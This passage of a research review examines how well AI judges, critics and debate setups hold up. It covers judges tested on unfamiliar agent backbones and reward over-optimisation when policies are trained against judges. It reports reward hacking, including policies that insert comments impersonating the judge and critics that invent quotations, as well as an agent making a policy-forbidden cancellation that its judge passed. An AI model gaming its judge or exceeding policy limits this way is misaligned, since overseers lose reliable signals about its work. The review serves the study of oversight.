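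The type of label seems the most likely explanation, because it is the only difference that either study tested while keeping the task and test backbones fixed. Adding rubric labels changed the result on Opus from −8.1 to +2.6 in the best case. Anomalies and most rubric features are visible in the record, but whether code survives depends partly on what people do after the record ends. A critic trained on survival therefore has to rely on signs that usually accompany it, and those signs may differ between models.

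This also limits what the *OpenClawBench* result can show. A judge may learn to recognise ignored errors in any model's runs but still be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar model has fixed a bug. Deciding whether the work is correct is harder, and the cross-backbone evidence for it is worse.

More variety in the tuning data probably helps too. *SWE-RM* (2025) trained a verifier for coding agents on runs by the model it would judge, on runs by Claude Sonnet 4, or on both. Training only on runs by the judged model sometimes gave the best result on a single measure, but training on both gave the best balance of AUC, calibration and ranking. Two sources are too few to show how many backbone models the tuning data should cover.

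### A stronger judge can make different mistakes

A prompted judge has no tuning data, so it can't overfit to a backbone in that data. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five runs at command-line tasks and improved the results in two further scaffolds, one running Claude Opus 4.6 and the other GPT-5.3-Codex. This shows that an untuned judge can be useful with more than one agent, but it doesn't separate the effects of scaffold and backbone, because both changed together.

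Other prompted judges do poorly even with familiar agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study of tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. The study tested five judges and five prompting strategies, and no pairing of judge and strategy had an AUC above 0.65.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) examined why judges fail on this benchmark. Agents running GPT-4.1 or the smaller GPT-4.1-mini handled airline and retail requests in 2,160 episodes. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation that airline policy didn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode. Im calls the agent's error a premature commitment, meaning that the agent changed the database when it should have refused.

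Two people labelled 120 of the episodes and confirmed 11 premature commitments. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, both with and without the policy document in its prompt. These included all ten on which the two annotators had agreed before discussing their disagreements. Im then gave the full records to this judge and to two stronger ones:

| Judge | Premature commitments passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
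|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 |

The weaker judges accepted nearly everything, even when given the policy document. Without the policy, the strongest judge caught more of the forbidden changes than the weaker ones did. When given the policy, it caught all of them but also rejected 40 of the 55 correct episodes. If a developer upgraded the judge and the agent's backbone at the same time, a difference like this between judges could easily be mistaken for a change in the agent. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%.

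The rule-based check in the last row compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one occurred. It doesn't use the agent's wording, so a new backbone's writing style can't affect the result. However, it caught only 24 of the 53 episodes in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing data. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. If a better backbone made fewer forbidden changes and more of these mistakes, the check would become less useful.

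### The same run in a different record

Im also tested a verifier that had to approve changes before the agent made them. It received a digest that kept only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one episode it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, because the order's status appeared at character 950 of a message and was cut from the digest.

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured this kind of failure by showing seven judge models the same runs in three altered forms. The first combined several operations into a single action. The second showed the result of work delegated to a second agent but not the work itself. The third replaced the earlier part of the run with a marker and kept the recent steps. Of the verdicts that had been correct on the original records, 31.0% were no longer correct with combined operations,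 30.9% with delegation and 20.3% with shortened histories.

A lost verdict could be a wrong answer or no usable answer. With combined operations, judges that answered directly gave a wrong answer in 15.8% of cases and no usable answer in 0.7%. Judges that first had to identify their evidence gave a wrong answer in 10.6% of cases and no usable answer in 24.0%. Requiring evidence first loses more verdicts but may be safer where a person can review the undecided cases.

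Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, but some of that recovery occurred because judges can change their verdicts even when the record stays the same. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, asking again with the same incomplete record recovered 22.5% to 33.1%, while restoring the exact steps recovered 73.6% to 82.5%. The loss rates leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right, so a loss of 31% doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 31 points.

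These results matter for backbone transfer because developers often adapt a scaffold to a particular model. If the new scaffold delegates more work or shortens its history sooner, the judge may do worse even if the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Keeping the scaffold fixed prevents this in a test, but developers who will change both the model and the scaffold need to test both changes.

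### Judges that accept nearly every run

The cross-backbone test makes sense only if the judge works on familiar backbones, and an untuned judge may not. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, asked a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters whether coding agents had resolved their issues. It recognised 51 of 14,704 failed runs as failures. Its accuracy was 57%, below the 66% it would have scored by accepting every run, partly because many of its responses didn't contain a readable verdict.

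Hu and Chong then trained the judge in two stages. In the first, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed run at the same issue and explained why their outcomes differed, and the judge learned from these explanations. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for verdicts that matched the unit test results.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
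| Untuned | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After learning from explanations | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

After the first stage, the judge was no more accurate than accepting every run would have been, but it could already distinguish successful runs from failed ones to some extent. The final judge still missed 36% of failures. Its accuracy was 82% on one source of tasks but 62% on another, where accepting every run would have scored 68%.

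All the records came from Qwen3-Coder-480B running in OpenHands, and Hu and Chong leave other models and scaffolds to future work. The figures therefore cover only agents built on a model the judge had already seen. A developer planning to use the judge with another model would have to measure how far the miss rate rises above 36%.

### What a fair claim of backbone transfer requires

A judge's results on one held-out backbone are a poor guide to its results on the next, as the spread in *OpenClawBench* shows. Researchers should hold out each backbone in turn and report the worst result as well as the average. If several backbones belong to one family, researchers should also hold out the whole family, since a judge tuned on two Qwen models has already seen much of how a third will behave. They should tune the judges they compare on the same number of records. Otherwise the judge tuned on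 fewer backbones may do worse only because it had less data.

They should compare runs of the same task within one backbone. They should also report the two kinds of error separately and give the untuned judge's score, as with a new domain.

A test of a judge is more useful if it includes errors with several degrees of unfamiliarity. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that writes tests to catch wrong code. Their evaluation separates familiar kinds of error, new kinds, errors from a generator excluded from training, and natural mistakes. The verifier rejected 87.4% of the wrong repairs in one fixed collection, but a single figure can't show how much worse a judge gets as the errors become less familiar.

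The most important test to add would use a backbone stronger than any in the tuning data. When researchers leave out a middling model, the judge has still learned from weaker and stronger ones, but when a developer adopts next year's model, the judge will have learned only from weaker ones. The gpt-oss-20B test doesn't cover this case, since four of the five backbones left in tuning were larger. Shi and colleagues come closer by leaving out every agent in turn, including the best, although their predictors had seen other agents attempt the same tasks.

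A good test would tune the judge on weaker backbones, then try it on two it has not seen, one about as strong as those and one much stronger. Suppose it catches 60% of the similar model's failures and 45% of the stronger model's, while a judge tuned on all the backbones catches 64% and 58%. Unfamiliarity then lowers the catch rate by 4 points for the similar model and 13 for the stronger one. The drop from 64% to 58% occurs even when the judge has seen both models, because the stronger model's failures are harder to catch.

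## Testing a weak judge together with debaters and critics

If a judge misses too many errors, its developer can give it help instead of replacing it. The help usually comes from a stronger model, which argues for an answer or criticises one, while the weaker judge still decides. The developer then has to test the judge and helper together, because the same judge may do well with one helper and badly with another.

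The help can take several forms:

- **Consultancy:** one model argues for an answer, and in some versions the judge can question it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position.
- **Debate:** two models argue for opposing answers, or one defends an answer and the other criticises it.
- **Single critique:** a model reads an answer once, states whether it agrees and gives its reasons. Nobody replies.

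In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, on the theory that refuting a lie should be easier than telling one convincingly.

### Why the early results disagreed

The first large gains came from experiments in which the judge lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters a text that the judge could not read. Model judges answered 76% of questions correctly with debate and 48% without it, while human judges answered 88% correctly with debate and 60% without it. Some of this gain probably came from judges learning what the text said rather than getting better at spotting bad arguments.

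Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate beat the judge's unaided answers when only the debaters could read the source text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but this comparison was unfair to consultancy because the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, so a judge that always believed it would score 50%, however capable the consultant was. When the models could choose which answer to defend, wrong answers still convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

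### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues avoided both complications. Their judges saw the whole task and the proposed answer, and no model had to defend a position it had not chosen. A stronger model, the proposer, answered 976 competitive programming problems or 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In consultancy, it then defended its answer in two speeches. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as a critic. The critic first said whether it agreed with the answer and why, and then both copies made two speeches. The judge decided whether the answer was correct.

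| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
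| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only correct verdicts and show how often the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input, instead of relying on what the other models wrote. Claude Opus made these assessments, and nobody has yet compared them with human ones.

In the three pairs where debate helped, macro-F1 rose by 7 to 16 points. The 7-point gain was for the larger Qwen pair with a simpler judge prompt. The judges improved mainly at rejecting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all answers. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted fell from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair, from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Opus.

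Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In these three pairs, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. For the larger Qwen pair, removing them also cut the estimated cost from 5.9 to 2.1 cents per problem. Adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer, instead of a critic, brought no clear improvement for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

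### An audit before deployment

Elasky and colleagues propose checking two things before using debate:

1. Does the critic classify answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer?
2. Does the judge check the critic's claims, or merely repeat them?

The first check needs a small set of labelled answers from the intended task. The critic and the unaided judge each mark every answer right or wrong, and the developer compares their macro-F1 scores. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic scored slightly lower than the gpt-oss judge and only 0.7 points higher than the Qwen3-4B judge, so neither judge had much to gain from it.

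The second check is to read the judge's reasoning. In one debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge responded with a table that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In another debate, a critic argued that a program accepted some impossible inputs. The larger Qwen judge then worked through a small input that neither debater had tried and found the fault.

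The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so testing for this would not have predicted where debate helped.

The audit is a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, because five pairs can't establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one of them would be enough. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, which could explain the benefit instead. The two null results don't exclude a small benefit, because the experiment could have missed a gain of about 3 to 5 points.

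The benefit of debate also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but stayed near 0.83 in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the larger judge and a simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, which was within the noise. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which made the smaller judge worse in consultancy but hardly affected it in debate. Roughly half of the original gain therefore came from the prompt making the judge worse in consultancy.

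A more basic problem is that, in the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have obtained nearly the same labels from the critic alone. A weaker judge is useful because the stronger model might be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to mislead. The results therefore don't show whether the judge would notice a dishonest critic. Engels and colleagues' estimates also suggest that debate becomes less reliable as the debaters' lead over the judge grows.

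### Human and model judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge's existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Judges chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other judges questioned a single consultant that had to argue for an assigned statement. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

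Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The difference is clearer in how people changed their minds. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. After a consultancy, 16 of 39 switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 to the wrong one. Consultancy changed more minds, but people who had been right were about as likely to switch as people who had been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly reports that, in one-sided conversations with language models, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had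 little confidence in their first answer.

The experiment is too small to show that debate leaves people more accurate than consultancy does. The debate group started ten points lower, and its final score was nine points higher, with a standard error of nearly eight points.

Results for AI judges were mixed. The table gives accuracy for six models that started from their own beliefs:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
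|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give the models true or false beliefs about each topic. With these prompts, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, so the paper's title is too sweeping. But the researchers told each judge both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some of the results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

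Carro and colleagues also doubt that the gap between debaters and judges was wide enough. They chose judges that scored below Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks, but acknowledge that the commercial judges were not far behind. These models probably knew many of the facts from training, which left debate little to add. The study also doesn't report how accurate the debater was on these questions.

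A narrow gap in ability between judge and debaters can't explain all the results, since Gemma was much weaker than the debaters and did far worse after reading their arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap is moderate, but the human judges, who presumably faced the widest gap, improved. People and language models differ in many ways besides ability, so a test of this explanation would have to vary the gap using only people or only models as judges.

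### Letting the advisers settle their disagreement

A weak judge may be unable to follow an argument between two experts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had the experts try to agree first. Two stronger models answered difficult multiple-choice questions independently, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which exactly one of them was right. In each turn, the models looked for the crux, the specific claim their disagreement depended on, and then either kept their answers or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns. The judge then read the discussion and gave a final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

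These are average accuracies across two pairs of consultants, three sets of questions and two judges:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant, without a judge | 64.6% |

Choosing at random between the two consultants' answers would score 50%, so the judges' improvement from 19.6% to 49.2% in debate shows only that narrowing the options to two helped them.

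With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can get useful information from the conflict itself. The comparison is only with debate, so it doesn't show that stronger judges would have done better without help. It also covers only one pair of consultants.

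Weak judges may do well with this method because it leaves them little to decide. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, so it is very unlikely to catch a wrong answer that both consultants settle on. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually agreed on the wrong answer. The judges scored about 38% on these questions, but 57% when they read the two models' separate arguments. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants reason honestly, so the method offers no protection against two models that mislead the judge together.

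### The weak model as critic

The weak model can instead give feedback and leave the decision to the strong one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't need to know the right answer, because pointing out a missing condition or an unchecked case may be enough.

| Test | One try, no critique | One try, with critique | Sixteen tries, no critique | Sixteen tries, with critique |
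|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

On the mathematics problems, the critic was Qwen3-1.7B, which could solve only 40% of them itself. Its comments helped Qwen3-8B solve two more of the 60 problems on the first try. In the sixteen-try figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, so a user would still need a way to pick out the correct attempt.

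Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt rather than from the critique. They did test bad critiques, choosing ones that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one when they could find any. With bad critiques, the strong model still reached 88.0% on IFEval over sixteen tries, keeping most of the gain from 77.8% to 90.8%. On GPQA Diamond, bad critiques removed the whole gain, so the critique's content clearly mattered there.

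Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer unaided as they would after a useful critique. At the best point in training, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval and from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 unseen science questions. By the end of training, the science score had fallen to 39.3%. They kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, which requires the gold labels that a weak supervisor is supposed to replace.

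### What a test of an assisted judge should report

Researchers should measure the accuracy of the judge and the helper separately as well as together, using a prompt that suits the judge when it works alone. Otherwise they can't tell whether the judge improved on the helper's answer or merely repeated it. If the help includes a second attempt at the task, they also need the score for a second attempt without help.

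Reports of these tests should also state what the judge could see, whether the helper chose its position, and how often the help turned a wrong verdict into a right one or a right verdict into a wrong one. The results apply only to the combination of judge, helper and prompts tested, so a developer who replaces any of them has to repeat the test.

Helpers can also expose errors in the gold labels. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, two of the researchers behind the five-pair study measured a false-positive rate of 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They traced the increase to faults in the tasks. In one task, the programs had to return every date in a range, including both ends. The range 1 to 10 January contains ten dates, but the tests required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the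 scoring counted this as a mistake. An automated review later found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Researchers should therefore recheck a sample of the cases where the assisted judge disagrees with the gold label.

The judge's accuracy when its helper is wrong may be the most revealing figure. Suppose a critic is right about 90 of 100 answers. One judge always follows the critic and scores 90%. Another checks the critic's claims, agreeing with 85 of the 90 correct assessments and overruling 5 of the 10 wrong ones, and also scores 90%. If a new critic is right only 60% of the time and the judges behave as before, the first judge's score drops to 60% and the second's to about 77%. Because a good critic makes few mistakes, an ordinary test contains few wrong critiques, but researchers can add more by showing the judge critiques they know to be wrong, including objections to correct answers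 and praise for faulty ones.

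## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

A fixed test measures a judge on answers collected in advance, but reinforcement learning changes the answers. The policy produces more of whatever scored well, including wrong answers that the judge accepted by mistake, so an unchanged judge can end up misjudging most of what it sees. This can happen even if the policy gets no stronger. Policies usually do get stronger as they train, though, and judges catch fewer errors from stronger generators.

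Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Another 60% are obviously wrong, and the judge accepts 10% of those. The last 10% contain a kind of error that this judge never notices. On a fixed test, the judge would accept 23% of wrong answers. Developers often penalise a policy for drifting from its starting point, and with such a penalty the ideal outcome of training is

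$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}$$

where p₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, r(y) is the chance that the judge accepts it, and t is the strength of training, which rises as the penalty shrinks.

| Training strength t | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 74% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 92% | 63% | 94% |
| 20 | 97% | 29% | 100% |

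At first, correct answers and unnoticed errors both replace the obvious errors, and accuracy doubles. Once the obvious errors are gone, training favours the unnoticed errors, because the judge accepts 100% of them but only 90% of correct answers. Accuracy then falls below where it started, while the judge's approval keeps rising.

### How to test a judge as a reward

Researchers call this over-optimisation. In the best-known study of it, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained policies to score well on the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large one rose and then fell.

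Researchers usually test a judge by training a policy on its scores alone and saving copies along the way. They score each copy on problems outside the training set, once with the judge and once with gold labels or a separate, stronger judge that has no influence on training. If the judge's scores rise while the other scores stay flat or fall, the policy is learning to exploit the judge.

Two extra runs make the result easier to interpret. A run with gold labels as the reward shows how much the policy could have improved with the same training. A run with random rewards shows what training does when the reward carries no information, which matters because some Qwen models get better at mathematics even then.

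The end of the curve usually matters more than its highest point, because finding the peak takes gold labels.

### Twelve pairs on school mathematics

In October 2026, Wang reported this test for 12 pairs of policy and judge. One of the judges was the 3-billion-parameter model that looked usable before training and later accepted 86% of wrong answers. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which could solve 33% and 61% of 200 held-out grade-school problems. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the answer key, and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no".

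The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same problem (eight here), and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Wang measures the damage with a "fooled fraction":

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR is the false-positive rate, and FPR₀ is its value before training. If a judge goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to 60%, it has lost half its ability to reject them, so h is 0.5. In the table, "depth" is the average of h over steps 101 to 150, and "onset" is the step at which h reached 0.3.

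| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC before training | Held-out answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Onset | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (starts at 0.33) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 49 | 0.37 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 17 | 0.82 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 23 | 0.67 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 17 | 0.85 |
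| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 19 | 0.83 |
| | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 13 | 0.99 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B (starts at 0.61) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 | 45 | 0.41 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.59 | 23 | 0.65 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | not recorded | 0.47 | 18 | 0.98 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.44 | 34 | 0.80 |
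| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.43 | 17 | 0.97 |

The share of answers the judge accepted rose wherever Wang recorded it. Averaged over repeated runs, the policy's accuracy did not rise more than 0.04 above its starting value at any checkpoint, which is about one standard error on 200 problems. In the worst case, the OLMo judge accepted nearly every answer from a policy that was right 2% of the time. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

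The training logs looked more encouraging, with accuracy on the answers sampled during training rising in 11 of the 12 pairs, by as much as 24 points for the smaller policy. In four of these cases, Wang compared randomly sampled answers with the policy's most likely answer. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's sampled answers improved by 23 points, but its most likely answers improved by only 3.5, which could be noise. The policy had mostly learned to give its most likely answer more consistently, so a developer who looked only at sampled accuracy would have overestimated what it had learned.

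To test whether the judges caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so for that policy the judges were the cause. The smaller policy improved by only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the training recipe may have been too weak to improve it with any reward. But the recipe doesn't explain the large losses, because the smaller policy was still at 0.32 after 150 steps of training with the answer key.

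Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one problem, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge still gave the answer a reward of 0.82. Such an answer doesn't look like an attempt to manipulate the judge, so a filter for suspicious text wouldn't catch it.

### The capability gap or the judge's own quality

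Accounts differ on whether the speed and depth of judge hacking depend on how capable the policy is relative to the judge or on the judge itself.

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", the model being trained. Their judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, accuracy reached 77.3%. The policy trained against the judge learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

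When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. These changes both made the judge worse and widened the gap between it and the policy, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

Wang's results on depth favour the judge account. Across the 12 pairs, policies tended to fool a judge less if it had a higher AUC before training (rank correlation with depth −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The capability gap correlated more weakly with depth (−0.30), and the interval includes zero. Within each model family, policies also fooled the larger judge less.

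Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance contradict the gap account on speed. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was about six times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the larger one. If the size gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion-parameter one. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. In the second comparison, the judge with the larger gap also failed sooner (19 steps against 37).

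Twelve pairs still can't separate the accounts, mainly because of how Wang defines the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

The accuracy is the policy's before training, so with only two policies, the second term takes only two values. Among the seven pairs that share the smaller policy, ranking the judges by gap gives the same order as ranking them by AUC. The two measures can rank pairs differently only when the policies differ, so there is little data to distinguish them. The difference between the two correlations with depth is −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. This interval is too narrow because the pairs share judges and policies.

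The study also provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the policy, which is the case Kenton and colleagues care about. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). The policy fooled this judge almost completely, but it fooled a larger judge almost completely too, so the study could not show whether a capability gap causes a judge to be fooled more thoroughly.

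A more direct test is to keep the judge fixed and change the policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did this for creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using 4-billion-parameter judges and policies of four sizes. When the judge reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the two smallest peaked at about step 460, near the end of the run. That fits the gap account. But when the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy over-optimised about as much as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Both accounts may be partly right, and the gap may matter more for some judges than for others.

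AUC is only a rough guide to how well a judge will hold up. With the larger policy, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same AUC, but the fooled fraction ended at 0.98 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.80 for Llama-3.2-3B. Wang tried to predict the results for three new judges before training against them. Ranking them by AUC gave the right order, which a random guess would do one time in six.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

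In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave the judge a critic, which was the same model as the policy but with a different prompt. If the judge gave the solution a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so it got a higher reward when it persuaded the judge that the solution was wrong. Training improved the model in both roles at once, which did not happen in the debate tests that used fixed models.

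With the critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their earlier accuracy for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and the policy stayed near its peak instead of declining. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the policy trained without a critic, whereas the usual PGR measures it from the supervisor.

Some of the stability could come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Slower training would delay hacking, though it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

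The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words solved this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, whether its prompt told it to be honest or to attack. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think the critic will probably hack the judge unless developers restrict it.

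With the weakened judge, an extra round in which the policy could reply to the critique raised its accuracy nearly to that of a policy trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round brought no advantage with the normal judge. Two simpler changes also failed to help. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking than showing it one, and making the policy write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

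### Judges that reason before scoring

Letting a judge reason before it gives a verdict usually makes it more accurate on a fixed test. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it also makes the judge's verdicts a better reward for training a model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge for replies to general chat requests. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. With judges that gave only a score, the policies ended up with nearly perfect rewards but poor scores from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose as well, slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000 and then quickly.

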